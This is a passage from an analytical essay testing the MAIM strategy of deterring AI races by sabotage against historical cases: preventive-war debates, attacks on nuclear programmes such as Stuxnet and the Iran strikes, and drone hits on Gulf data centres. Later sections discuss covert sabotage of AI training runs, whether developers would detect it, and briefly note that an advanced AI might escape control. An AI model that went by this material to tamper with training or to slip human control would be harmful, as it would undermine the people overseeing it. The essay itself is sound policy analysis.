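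In his 1947 article on containment, the policy of patiently resisting Soviet expansion, the diplomat George Kennan had already warned against "threats or blustering", because a government that cares about its prestige may be unable to give way to a public threat even when giving way would be sensible. This argument also applies to Russell's ultimatum, and Blitz regards Russell's failure to answer it as a weakness in his plan. Any strategy of open threats has the same problem, including one directed at AI projects, because a government that halts a project after a warning will appear to its public and allies to have backed down.

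American officials considered preventive war again once the Soviet Union began testing thermonuclear weapons. In September 1953 Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that if an indefinite arms race became too costly, the United States might have to consider whether its duty to future generations required it to start a war at the best moment. The following spring, according to David Alan Rosenberg's *The Origins of Overkill* (1983), a Joint Chiefs of Staff study group suggested considering whether to provoke a war deliberately before Soviet thermonuclear weapons became a real menace. The Army's chief of staff, Matthew Ridgway, replied that this was contrary to every principle on which the nation had been founded.

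Eisenhower wondered what anyone would do with a victory that left the land from the Elbe to Vladivostok in ruins and without a government. In August 1954 he told reporters that he would not listen seriously to anyone who proposed preventive war. The basic national security policy he approved in January 1955 ruled out preventive war and acts intended to provoke a war.

### Why a declining state might prefer to fight now

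Hendrycks and colleagues support their point about preventive action by citing *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), in which the political scientist James Fearon asks why states fight when war destroys things they could have shared. One of his answers is a commitment problem. A rising state may sincerely promise not to exploit its future strength, but nothing will hold it to the promise once it is strong.

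An example shows how this can lead to war. Suppose two states are bargaining over a territory that yields 100 units of benefit a year, for two years. State A is stronger now but declining, and state B is rising. If they fight in the first year, A has an 80 per cent chance of winning, and the winner takes the territory's whole yield for both years. If they wait until the second year, A's chance falls to 30 per cent and only that year's yield is at stake. A war in either year reduces each side's benefit by 20 units.

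- Fighting now is worth 0.8 × 200 − 20 = 140 to A, and 0.2 × 200 − 20 = 20 to B.
- Fighting in the second year would be worth only 0.3 × 100 − 20 = 10 to A, so B can keep the peace that year by leaving A just 10.
- If A waits, the most it can get is all 100 in the first year and 10 in the second, or 110.

A therefore prefers to fight now, although a deal could leave both states better off. If B let A have the whole yield in the first year and half in the second, A would get 150 and B would get 50. But A has no reason to believe the offer, because in the second year B can cut A's share from 50 to 10 and A will have no good response. Neither state has misjudged the other, and B may have no aggressive plans.

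The result depends on the numbers. If A's chance of winning falls only to 70 per cent, A can expect up to 150 from peace and has no reason to fight. The same is true if a war costs 70, which reduces the value of fighting now to 90, or if victory lasts only a year, because A then bears the cost of a war and still faces a stronger B in the second year. American officials who considered attacking China's nuclear programme debated much the same questions: how much a Chinese bomb would change, what an attack would cost, and how long its effects would last.

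### Kennedy, Johnson and the Chinese bomb

*Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000), which Hendrycks and colleagues cite, is the best-documented account of those arguments. One adviser recalled that Kennedy expected a Chinese nuclear test to be "the most significant and worst event of the 1960s". William Foster, who ran the government's arms control agency, remembered Kennedy musing that an anonymous plane might destroy China's few facilities. In January 1963 McGeorge Bundy told the head of the CIA, John McCone, that Kennedy thought a nuclear China would be intolerable and wanted to be ready to act.

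Kennedy first looked to Moscow for help, since it had stopped assisting China's nuclear programme and was quarrelling openly with Beijing. Bundy raised the matter with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, in May 1963, but Dobrynin complained instead about an American plan to give West Germany a part in a NATO nuclear force. A Pentagon official, Arthur Barber, wrote a paper on joint measures ranging from political persuasion to the bombing of China by American and Soviet aircraft. In July, when Averell Harriman went to Moscow to negotiate a ban on most nuclear tests, Kennedy told him to find out whether Khrushchev would take action against China's programme or accept American action.

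Khrushchev was not interested. He told Harriman that nuclear weapons would make China more restrained, since the countries that lacked them shouted the loudest. Historians disagree about what Kennedy meant by "action". Lawrence Freedman argues Kennedy had nothing specific in mind and was not pressing for a strike, whereas Burr and Richelson think he was willing to consider one. The military planning of that year makes Burr and Richelson's interpretation more plausible.

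In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs sent the Pentagon a list of ways to coerce China, including propaganda, sabotage, a blockade, conventional bombing and the use of a single tactical nuclear weapon. In a covering note, Curtis LeMay, the Air Force general then acting as chairman, called overt force unrealistic because China could retaliate, the war could spread, and Washington would struggle to justify its actions. He thought Soviet cooperation could make the difference between escalation and a quick Chinese surrender.

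At the end of July the Pentagon asked for a plan for a conventional air attack. The chiefs delivered one in December, but it required so many sorties that they also suggested studying a nuclear attack. Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's ruler, visited Washington in September and proposed sending commandos against the nuclear sites. Kennedy asked whether it was possible to fly 300 to 500 men as far as Baotou, in northern China, without losing the planes. He did not want another Bay of Pigs, the failed 1961 invasion of Cuba by CIA-trained exiles. American and Taiwanese officials agreed to study the idea further. Bundy later dismissed all this as "talk, not serious planning or real intent", but the declassified plans contradict him. Hendrycks and colleagues are right that the United States seriously considered an attack.

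Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, did much to change the government's mind. In a study he circulated in October 1963, he argued that a small Chinese arsenal would not alter the balance of power in Asia, because China could not devastate the United States as the United States could devastate China. Even intercontinental missiles would not remove this "basic asymmetry", he wrote, as quoted in The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017). He expected Chinese leaders to remain cautious and to value the bomb mainly as a deterrent, and he saw little need to change American policy beyond reassuring allies.

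Robert Johnson then examined the options for an attack, in a study he finished in April 1964. American bombers would need many sorties, the CIA had no suitable agents in China, and Taiwan could not mount an air raid without obvious American help. A team of 100 Taiwanese saboteurs could seriously damage a plant but not destroy it completely. At best, an attack would delay China's nuclear program by perhaps four or five years, after which China would probably rebuild underground with better air defences. China might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. He saw real advantages in success, above all that India and Japan would have less reason to build bombs, but he recommended force only as a response to major Chinese aggression. Dean Rusk sent President Lyndon Johnson a summary with that conclusion.

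Bundy thought the State Department was underrating the political effects of a Chinese bomb, and he remained attracted to an attack. But on 15 September 1964 he met with the president, Rusk, McNamara and McCone, and recorded that they would rather let China test than make an unprovoked attack on their own. They would reconsider attacking the nuclear sites if they were fighting China for some other reason, and Rusk would ask Moscow once more about joint action. When Bundy saw Dobrynin ten days later, the ambassador spoke as if his government already took a Chinese bomb for granted. The president was also campaigning for election and did not want a confrontation. China exploded its first bomb on 16 October.

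The test showed how poorly American intelligence had understood China's nuclear program. Analysts had assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, as the first bombs of the other nuclear powers had, and they mistook a plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor. They thought the uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou was unfinished, but it had produced its first weapons-grade uranium by mid-January 1964. In late August, satellite photographs showed that a test site in western China was nearly ready, yet the analysts still expected no test before the end of the year. Seven weeks later, China tested a uranium bomb. A raid on Baotou that summer, of the kind Robert Johnson thought saboteurs could conceivably carry out, would probably have risked a war without stopping the test.

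### Moscow asks the same question in 1969

Five years later the Soviet Union considered attacking China. Soviet and Chinese troops fought over an island in the Ussuri River in March 1969, and clashes continued into the summer. On 18 August Boris Davydov, a Soviet diplomat in Washington, asked William Stearman of the State Department over lunch what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. Later that month Richard Helms, the head of the CIA, told reporters that Moscow had been sounding out other communist governments about such a strike.

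The Nixon administration wanted better relations with Beijing and gave the Soviets no encouragement. Nixon had told his advisers that the United States could not allow China to be smashed, and on 5 September a senior State Department official warned publicly that Washington would be deeply concerned if the quarrel escalated. Six days later the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, met his Chinese counterpart, Zhou Enlai, at Beijing airport. Border talks opened in October, and the Soviet Union never attacked.

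Historians still dispute whether Moscow was preparing a strike or trying to frighten Beijing into negotiating. Michael Gerson, in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (2010), argues that Chinese leaders had discounted the earlier threats and took them seriously only when they learned that Soviet officials were asking foreign governments how they would react. If he is right, the crisis is a better example of a successful threat than either case that Hendrycks and colleagues chose. But the threat changed Chinese policy only on the border. China tested two more nuclear weapons in late September 1969, between the airport meeting and the start of the talks, and kept building missiles.

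### Whether the same reasons apply to AI

The officials who decided against attacking gave several reasons, and some of them apply to AI better than others.

| Reason for holding back | Who gave it | Does it apply to AI? |
|---|---|---|
| The rival's weapon would not change the balance of power much | Robert Johnson on China | Not if superintelligence is decisive, which critics dispute |
| The rival could retaliate | NSC 68's planners on Europe; LeMay and Robert Johnson on China | More strongly, since both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons and China in 1964 had none |
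| An attack would only buy time | Robert Johnson | Yes, but delay is what MAIM's supporters want |
| Planners might miss important targets | Robert Johnson | Partly: a huge data centre is easy to find, but the work inside it is not easy to identify |
| The public and allies would condemn it | NSC 68's planners, Ridgway, Robert Johnson | Yes for bombing, less for sabotage that a state can deny |
| No other great power would help | LeMay, Robert Johnson | Yes: in a contest between the United States and China there is no third power of similar strength to enlist |

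Most of the disagreement is about how much difference superintelligence would make. The United States could tolerate a Chinese bomb because its own arsenal would still deter China. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that a nuclear arsenal would not deter a rival whose superintelligence can find submarines and stop missiles. In Fearon's terms, the declining state's chances of winning a war would fall almost to nothing and stay there. A government that believed this would have a much stronger motive to attack than Kennedy had.

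Fearon himself doubts that the shift would be so large. In an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that AI able to match people at most kinds of work will neither make a disarming first strike reliable nor provide a perfect defence. Nobody could test either one realistically, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or find other ways to deliver them. Mazarr objects that superintelligence will come in many small steps and unevenly across fields. If so, no single step may be large enough to make fighting worthwhile, just as a fall from 80 to 70 per cent was too small in the example.

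But governments act on what they believe. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, points out that fear of a disarming strike could provoke an attack even if the strike were technically impossible. Kennedy was more alarmed about China than his own government's analysis supported, and his alarm led the Pentagon and the CIA to start planning.

Parts of this history support MAIM and parts count against it. Presidents, generals and philosophers were tempted by preventive war, and in 1963 the Kennedy administration drew up target lists and made diplomatic approaches. That supports the claim that leaders may consider attacking an AI project. But the United States did not attack the Soviet Union when only the United States had atomic bombs, or China before China had any. The Soviet Union held back in 1969 with an arsenal far larger than China's. These were much better odds than the United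 States or China would have against the other today. This restraint counts against the prediction that states *will* attack, although the evidence is incomplete because Kennedy died while the planning was still under way and nobody knows what he would have decided.

Supporters of MAIM can reply that the leaders of the 1950s and 1960s were mostly weighing open attacks that could start a war, whereas a state would lose much less by using sabotage. Fearon's logic partly supports this reply. In the example, suppose that A can sabotage B's rise at a loss of 5 to itself, with an 80 per cent chance of keeping A's odds in the second year where they are now. A's expected share in the second year rises from 10 to 50, so waiting is now worth as much as 145, more than the 140 it could expect from war. A state might tamper with a rival's computers even if it would never bomb that rival. Robert Johnson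 similarly judged covert action the most politically feasible way to attack China's programme, provided that the United States could hide its role.

The planners of 1964 lacked a good way to sabotage China's nuclear program. They would have had to fly a hundred men deep into China, and the survivors could have revealed who sent them. A cyberattack needs no aircraft or commandos, and Mueller notes that the victim of a covert attack may not know whom to punish. The calculation also assumes that B does not find out and retaliate. If discovery led to war, sabotage would bring much of the harm that made the Kennedy and Johnson administrations hesitate.

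## Sabotage and strikes that were carried out

Unlike the American planners of 1964, several governments have found ways to reach a rival's nuclear plants and have attacked them. American aircraft bombed Iran's enrichment plants three months before Hendrycks and Khoja named American action against Iran, rather than MAD, as the closer parallel to MAIM. If they are right, the case for MAIM depends on how well sabotage and bombing have worked, and on whether anyone has tried them against a country as strong as China or the United States.

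| Target | Attacker | Damage | Delay | What the target state did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vemork heavy-water plant, Norway, 1942–44 | Britain, Norwegian commandos, the United States | Wrecked equipment, a bombed plant, a sunken ferry | Months at a time, but probably none to a German bomb | Germany repaired the plant, then tried to move the heavy water |
| Osirak reactor, Iraq, 1981 | Israel | Reactor destroyed | Disputed | Iraq began a secret enrichment programme |
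| Al Kibar reactor, Syria, 2007 | Israel | Reactor wrecked before it ran | Apparently permanent | Syria bulldozed the site |
| Natanz enrichment plant, Iran, about 2009–10 (Stuxnet) | The United States and Israel, by most accounts | About 1,000 centrifuges | Little or none to two years | Iran replaced the machines and added thousands more |
| Iran's enrichment plants, June 2025 and again in 2026 | Israel and the United States | Most plants destroyed or badly damaged | For 2025, a few months to two years | Iran shut out inspectors and has not visibly rebuilt |

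### Vemork

The Vemork plant in German-occupied Norway made heavy water, a rare form of water that lets a reactor run on natural uranium. *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann's survey of attacks on nuclear facilities, begins with this plant, which the Allies believed was the main bottleneck in Germany's bomb programme.

The first British commandos sent to sabotage the heavy water plant at Vemork, Norway, came by glider in November 1942 and never reached it. In February 1943 a team of Norwegians blew up the cells that concentrated the heavy water, but the Germans had the plant working again within months. In November 1943 Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on it and set production back a few more months. The Germans then gave up on Vemork and loaded the remaining heavy water onto a ferry, which saboteurs sank in a Norwegian lake in February 1944.

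It took the Allies fifteen months and four operations to put one plant out of use, in a country where much of the population was on their side. The operations probably had no effect on Germany's prospects of building a bomb. By mid-1942, unknown to the Allies, German leaders had decided that a bomb would come too late for the war and had kept the project small. The attacks hampered a reactor experiment that never achieved a sustained chain reaction.

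### Osirak and Iraq's second programme

In the 1970s Iraq bought a research reactor, Osirak, from France. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a bomb. According to Iranians.global, Israeli agents damaged the reactor's core with a bomb in spring 1979, while it was in a French port. Iranian jets attacked the reactor in September 1980, days after Iraq invaded Iran, but did little damage. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed it, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

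Many American officials came to regard the raid as a model. Dick Cheney, the defence secretary during the 1991 Gulf War, thanked the Israeli pilots for making his job easier. Iraq entered that war without a nuclear bomb. The raid had deprived Iraq of its main supplier, France, which refused to help with the nuclear programme afterwards (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2012, *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*).

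Dan Reiter, a political scientist at Emory University, called this success a myth. In a 2004 policy brief, whose summary the blog Duck of Minerva reprints, he argued that the raid did not substantially delay Iraq's nuclear programme and may have hastened it. Osirak was a poor route to a bomb because France had supplied it for peaceful purposes and international inspectors had access to it. After the raid, Saddam Hussein put far more money and people into a different method, uranium enrichment, and hid the work. By Reiter's figures, which RealClearWorld's *The New Conventional Wisdom on Osirak?* (2012) repeats, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion.

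Those figures do not establish that the raid caused the growth. Iraq was fighting a long war with Iran, and Saddam might have expanded the programme anyway. There is better evidence that the raid changed Iraq's method. The Duelfer Report, the American government's study of Iraqi weapons after the 2003 invasion, concluded that losing the reactor and failing to replace it compelled Iraq to pursue secret enrichment by the mid-1980s. Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited* (2005) quotes the passage. A brief from Harvard's Belfer Center adds that such an attack can give other countries a false sense of security, because they no longer see a programme that has become secret.

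Both sides can be partly right. The raid closed the plutonium route, and Iraq still had no bomb ten years later. But by then Iraq had a larger programme that its enemies knew less about. In 1991 American aircraft missed many of the nuclear sites they aimed at and did not attack others because nobody in Washington knew they existed. After the war, inspectors with the right to go almost anywhere found and dismantled most of the rest.

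### Syria

The Israeli raid of September 2007 is the clearest success. Syria was building a reactor at al Kibar with North Korean help, and Israeli aircraft destroyed it in one night before it was switched on. Syria bulldozed the remains, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more, and is not known to have built another. Few governments complained. Israel had earlier asked George W. Bush to bomb the site. He thought the mission would be easy but refused because he expected "severe blowback" from an attack without warning or announced justification.

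Fuhrmann and Kreps think Israel could stop the Iraqi and Syrian reactors because each country had put its essential facilities in one place. Syria also depended on a foreign supplier, and civil war broke out there less than four years after the raid, so it had little chance to try again. The raid may have ended Syria's programme, but a richer, more stable country might have treated it as only a setback.

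### Stuxnet

Hendrycks and colleagues cite Stuxnet, a computer worm, as the model for covert sabotage of AI training. Most accounts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has admitted responsibility. The worm infected the control systems of Iran's Natanz plant, where thousands of fast-spinning machines called centrifuges enriched uranium. It changed the centrifuges' speed until some broke, while the operators' instruments showed nothing unusual.

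Iran had to replace about 1,000 centrifuges. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis puts this at about 11 per cent of those the Stuxnet worm could have hit. The report was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants an international halt to frontier AI development. *The New York Times* reported in 2012 that Obama administration officials believed the sabotage had set Iran back by eighteen months to two years. Outside experts were sceptical because Iran's output of enriched uranium had recovered quickly and kept rising.

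Stuxnet's effect on Iran's nuclear programme was modest and did not last. By late 2013 Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges, roughly twice as many as when Stuxnet was active. Under the nuclear agreement of 2015 it put some 13,000 of them into storage, more than ten times as many as Stuxnet had broken. Stuxnet is still as impressive an example of secret access to a guarded plant as Hendrycks and colleagues suggest.

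### The strikes on Iran since 2025

Israel had been attacking Iran's programme in other ways for years, including by killing scientists. Researchers at Georgia Tech found that at least four countries have captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists in nine national nuclear programmes, starting with the Allied and Soviet hunt for German physicists. MAIM's list of sabotage methods does not include killing scientists.

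On 13 June 2025 Israel began openly bombing Iran, and the United States joined nine days later with bombs designed to reach deeply buried targets. Over twelve days the two countries destroyed or badly damaged all but one of Iran's enrichment plants, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the programme. In a leaked early assessment, the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that they had delayed it by a few months. In July the Pentagon's spokesman put the delay at up to two years.

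The remaining plant is at Isfahan. Iran declared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing started first. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material. It also cannot account for Iran's stockpile of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade. According to the estimate in Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026), that would be enough for up to ten bombs with further processing.

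The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026 and hit more nuclear sites. Trump gave preventing an Iranian bomb as one of the main reasons, eight months after declaring the nuclear programme obliterated. Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026) reports that the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, told the UN Security Council in October that his agency had seen no repair work at any of the damaged facilities since June 2025.

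Iran has apparently gone about a year and a half without rebuilding any of the plants that were the core of its programme, which is a considerable result. But two much stronger air forces had to bomb the country in two separate years to achieve it, and the second campaign grew into a regional war. It is hard to estimate how long Iran would now need to build a bomb, because no outsider knows where the uranium is or whether the plant at Isfahan works.

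### Who attacks whom

Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks on nuclear facilities or materials between 1941 and the early 2010s, all on countries without nuclear weapons. Most took place during wars already under way, such as the Iran–Iraq War, in which Iraq repeatedly bombed an unfinished Iranian power station at Bushehr. Fuhrmann and Kreps found only two peacetime strikes up to 2012, the Israeli raids on Iraq and Syria. Their count excludes Stuxnet because it covers only military strikes.

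An earlier statistical study, *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2009), compared attacks made or seriously considered from 1941 to 2000. The likelihood of an attack depended on how threatening the attacker found the prospect of that particular country having a bomb. It did not seem to depend on whether the target could retaliate or whether other countries would condemn the attack. A history of violent conflict between the two countries was one of the best predictors, with an estimated coefficient of 2.845 and a standard error of 1.006. Fox and colleagues got the same figures when they re-ran the original data and code in 2020, which confirms the arithmetic but not the choice of cases.

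This gives supporters of MAIM some encouragement, since they also expect frightened governments to accept serious consequences. But the study covers only targets without nuclear weapons, and the retaliation that failed to deter the attackers was conventional. A government thinking of bombing data centres in China or the United States would have to consider nuclear retaliation.

No major nuclear power has suffered an attack of this sort on its nuclear programme. The nearest case is Iraq's 1991 Scud missile attack on the Dimona reactor in Israel, which already had nuclear weapons. The missiles missed by a wide margin. Fuhrmann also describes attacks that governments, or factions within them, considered but did not carry out. The intended targets were the Soviet Union, China, Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea, all of which already had the bomb or later built it. Attackers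 did damage facilities in, or belonging to, Germany, Iraq, Iran and Syria, none of which is known to have built one.

Much of this pattern probably comes from the attackers' choice of targets, which makes it a weaker argument for striking than it first appears. Governments attacked programmes that were weak, exposed or already at war with them, and held back from strong or well-protected ones, which were also the most likely to succeed. Germany had shelved its bomb project before the first commandos landed, and Iraq's programme ended only after a lost war and years of inspections.

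Iran fits this pattern less well. In January 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps thought a strike there was less likely than the news suggested, partly because Israel and Iran had never fought each other directly. The two countries first did so in 2024, and Israel's bombing campaign came the following year. Fuhrmann and Kreps also expected a strike to achieve little, because Iran's sites were scattered, some might be secret, and its engineers could rebuild fairly quickly. They were right that attackers might not know where everything was, but Iran has not rebuilt so far.

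### Whether an AI project is easier to stop

Hendrycks and colleagues think an AI project is an easier target than a nuclear programme because its buildings are exposed, its security is lax and its chip supply is fragile. They also argue that a government could not easily protect the project by building underground, as Iran did. They estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, adding several years, and that the whole project would cost several hundred billion dollars. The data centre would be very hard to cool and almost impossible to enlarge if the next model needed ten times as many chips. Insiders and hackers could still get at it, and a rival could sabotage it during construction.

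Sabotage might also be easier to hide in an AI project than in a centrifuge hall. The outcome of a training run, the months-long process in which a model learns from data, is hard to predict even when nothing is wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an attacker could exploit this unpredictability so that the developer blames a disappointing model on bad luck.

Abecassis doubts that this would stop anyone. His essay for MIRI notes that developers monitor a model's performance closely throughout training, so they would probably notice interference before the end. They also save copies of the model during training and can return to the last good one. Suppose a run takes 100 days and the developer saves a copy every day. If engineers notice tampering ten days after it begins, they lose ten days of work. If nobody notices until the run is over, they lose everything since the tampering began,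 up to the full 100 days. Covert sabotage therefore works well only if it stays hidden for a long time, and Abecassis disagrees with Hendrycks and colleagues about how likely that is.

Malware that destroys hardware, as Stuxnet did, would have trouble reaching enough AI chips. Stuxnet reached only about a ninth of the machines at Natanz, even though they were of similar types and in one place. AI chips come in several makes, and different companies run them at many sites. Once the first chips failed, operators elsewhere could protect theirs just by switching off the power. Abecassis thinks missiles and drones would also struggle to reach enough of the hardware.

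He also draws on tabletop exercises, in which people play governments and companies in an imagined crisis. In the games he describes, the American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both. He had not seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halted development. He admits that the sample is small. The results also depend on what the organisers assume about sabotage, so they are better evidence of what informed people expect than of what would happen.

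Of their weaknesses, developers could probably do least about their dependence on a few chip factories, since nobody can restore a factory from a saved copy. But interrupting the supply of chips would take effect slowly, because the chips already installed would keep running, and a project close to superintelligence might not need any more.

### Data centres hit in the Gulf

Early on 1 March 2026, in the first days of the war, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Debris from another strike damaged a third in Bahrain. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* describes the strikes as the first use of physical force against public cloud facilities. Banking, payment and ride-hailing services across the Gulf failed for more than 24 hours, according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

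Besides the direct hits, AWS reported power loss, and water damage from fighting the fires. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that in September AWS announced it could not recover data held only in one of its three Emirati zones, and that its Bahrain region was effectively offline. Cruise missiles had by then hit the Bahrain site as well, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Most customers, though, had resumed work months earlier by loading backups at data centres in other regions.

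These were commercial facilities serving banks and businesses, not known sites for training frontier AI, and Iran was not trying to stop an AI project. The RUSI analysts think Iran wanted to harm America's partners and disrupt daily life, and that it probably didn't know whether the buildings did any military work. The strikes therefore provide little evidence for the motive that MAIM assumes. They do give fairly good support to Hendrycks and colleagues' view that data centres are vulnerable, because drones far cheaper and slower than the hypersonic missiles Hendrycks and colleagues had in mind put large data centres out of action for more than six months.

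The customers' recovery supports Abecassis, because they moved their work elsewhere while the buildings stayed shut. An AI developer with good backups could do the same if it had enough spare chips at other sites, but this is much harder for a project that already uses most of the chips it can get. Amazon can absorb the loss of three data centres in a year when it plans to invest $220 billion, but a laboratory could not absorb the loss of its only large training site.

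In April Iran also threatened Stargate UAE, a $30 billion AI data centre under construction in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI and its partners. It released a video with a map of the site, whose location was not public. Iran had not carried out the threat when OECD's *Iran Threatens Destruction of Stargate AI Data Center in Abu Dhabi* (2026) recorded it a few days later. In September the Emirati developer, G42, said work was going ahead as planned.

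The Emirates are nevertheless changing the larger project to which Stargate belongs, having begun to reconsider their AI plans soon after Iran's first strikes. The project was to be a single campus of 26 square kilometres, drawing five gigawatts. Officials now expect to spread most of it across the country, with air defences, and may put some of it underground or inside mountains, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Reuters could not establish what this would cost or how long it would take, so its report does not refute the claim that burying a giant training centre is impractical. Dispersal is another way to protect a project, though Hendrycks and colleagues say less about it. Iraq spread out and hid its nuclear work after the attack on Osirak, and AI developers can already train a single model across several sites, as Google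 did with an early version of Gemini in 2023.

### Delay measured against a lead

Hendrycks and Khoja can accept much of this, because they want only to postpone the most dangerous projects. They think sabotage is useful even against a rival that refuses to stop, because it slows the rival and forces it to spend money on protection. So the important question is how much a delay is worth.

Nuclear planners measured a delay against the date of the first bomb, but in AI the comparison is with the leading country's advantage. If that country is six months ahead, as Wildeford and Delaney estimated for the United States, an attack that delays it by two months cuts its lead to four, and two more such attacks would erase it. If both countries sabotage each other, as in the tabletop games, and each works at half its former speed, the country behind needs twelve months to do what would have taken six,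 so the leader's advantage doubles in calendar time. Both countries then have more time to make AI safe, but the country that feared its rival's monopoly is no better off.

A delay would help a saboteur least during an intelligence recursion. Suppose AI systems doing research have made the leader's progress ten times as fast as its rival's, and an attack stops the project for a month. The rival gains a month of ordinary progress, which the leader makes up in a little over three days after restarting. The saboteur would have to attack again each time the project restarted, or use the pause to secure something more lasting, such as inspections. Israel and the United States resumed bombing Iran after eight months, and inspectors are still waiting for access.

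## Whether the threat of sabotage deters as nuclear retaliation does

Sabotage that only delays a project has to continue for as long as the rival keeps trying. A threat that works takes much less effort, because nobody has to carry it out. For decades the nuclear powers have kept weapons ready to answer a nuclear attack, and none has launched one against another. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the prospect of sabotage to restrain a government in much the same way when it is considering a bid for superintelligence.

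Under MAD, retaliation follows the attack it is meant to deter, but under MAIM, sabotage has to happen before the rival's project succeeds. A country with secure submarines can wait until it is certain who attacked it and still retaliate. Mazarr points out that a state which reaches superintelligence before its rivals strike could then prevent them from striking at all. The rivals therefore have to act without knowing how much time they have left.

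*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theory paper on the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), gives a formula for the nuclear case. Let π be the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate, V the value of succeeding, D the damage from retaliation and I the cost of acting. Striking first pays only if

V > (I + (1 − π)D) / π

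Suppose that I is 10 and D is 1,000. If the attacker has an even chance of disarming its enemy, victory must be worth more than 1,020 to justify the attack. If the chance is one in ten, victory must be worth more than 9,100. Either a more destructive war or a more secure second strike makes attacking less attractive.

The paper finds no equivalent deterrent in a race to AGI. The state that builds AGI first faces no retaliation, and a state that waits does not make a catastrophe less likely, because its rival may go ahead anyway. Neither side therefore has a reason to hold back, even if both expect an enormous disaster. MAIM is meant to change this by adding a penalty for going first, but that penalty is usually the loss of a project, which is far less severe than the loss of a country threatened under MAD.

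### The seven features of MAD

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that they think make MAD work and look for each in MAIM. They find four missing and three doubtful.

| Feature | In MAD | In MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| A clear red line | A nuclear launch is unmistakable | Missing: AI improves gradually |
| A visible attack | The victim sees the missiles in time to react | Missing: a rival may hide its project, or outsiders may misjudge it |
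| Clear attribution | The victim knows who launched | Missing: an AI attack could imitate another country's methods |
| Retaliatory forces that survive | A first strike cannot destroy them all | Doubtful: nobody knows what future AI attacks could disable |
| Retaliation that succeeds | The enemy cannot intercept it | Doubtful: developers may rebuild or move their work |
| Weapons that stay under control | Warheads do nothing until somebody launches them | Doubtful: an advanced AI might escape control |
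| Mutual understanding | Each side knows that attacking brings disaster | Missing so far: governments do not yet think in MAIM's terms |

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this criticism judges MAIM by the standards of a different kind of deterrence. Under MAIM, a state disrupts a rival's project because it considers the project an imminent threat, so it doesn't need forces that can survive a first strike. It also doesn't need to prove who attacked it, because no attack has happened yet. A developer who expects sabotage has reason to hold back even if no one could trace the saboteur.

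This reply deals well with two of the seven features, attribution and surviving forces. Wildeford and Delaney worry about attributing attacks carried out by AI, such as a swarm of drones with no clear operator, but MAIM responds to a building project whose owner is usually obvious. The possibility of losing control of an AI may even help MAIM by giving rivals a second reason to intervene. But a threat of sabotage still needs a recognisable trigger, a way to detect it and an effective response, and the other side has to understand all of this in advance.

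Anonymous sabotage also conflicts with another part of Hendrycks and Khoja's case. They want states to use limited attacks to show growing alarm and warn a rival early that it has crossed a line. The warning works only if the rival knows who attacked and what it should stop doing. A developer that blames a failed training run on bad luck won't know it has been warned. Sabotage can delay a project even if no one identifies the saboteur, but changing a government's policy that way is much harder.

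Hendrycks and Khoja are right that MAIM does not have to resemble MAD to work, but this defence means that MAD's record offers little support for MAIM. The long absence of nuclear war is evidence about the threat of retaliation between countries that could destroy each other. The closest evidence about threats to disable unfinished projects comes from attacks on nuclear programmes. Wildeford and Delaney themselves lend slight support to that comparison when they note that, for a country outside the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, building the bomb is itself the red line. MAIM would extend this rule from countries like Iran to the great powers, which have never accepted it for themselves.

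### How reliable the sabotage must be

Hendrycks and Khoja also say that MAD succeeded even though its assumptions did not hold perfectly. A simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows why MAIM may have less room for error.

Suppose that a successful bid for superintelligence is worth G to a state, that a disabled project costs it C, and that sabotage succeeds with probability q. If staying out is worth 0, the bid is worth (1 − q)G − qC on average. The threat deters a state that goes by averages when this is negative, which means when

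q > G / (G + C)

With G at 100 and C at 20, q must exceed 0.83. Saboteurs would have to stop about five bids in six.

By the same formula, if a nuclear attack would also gain the attacker 100 but lose it 10,000 if the victim retaliated, any chance of retaliation above 1 per cent is enough to deter it. MAD could therefore deter despite serious doubts about whether missiles would work or whether a president would give the order, but a threat whose main penalty is a wrecked project can't deter if doubts are that large.

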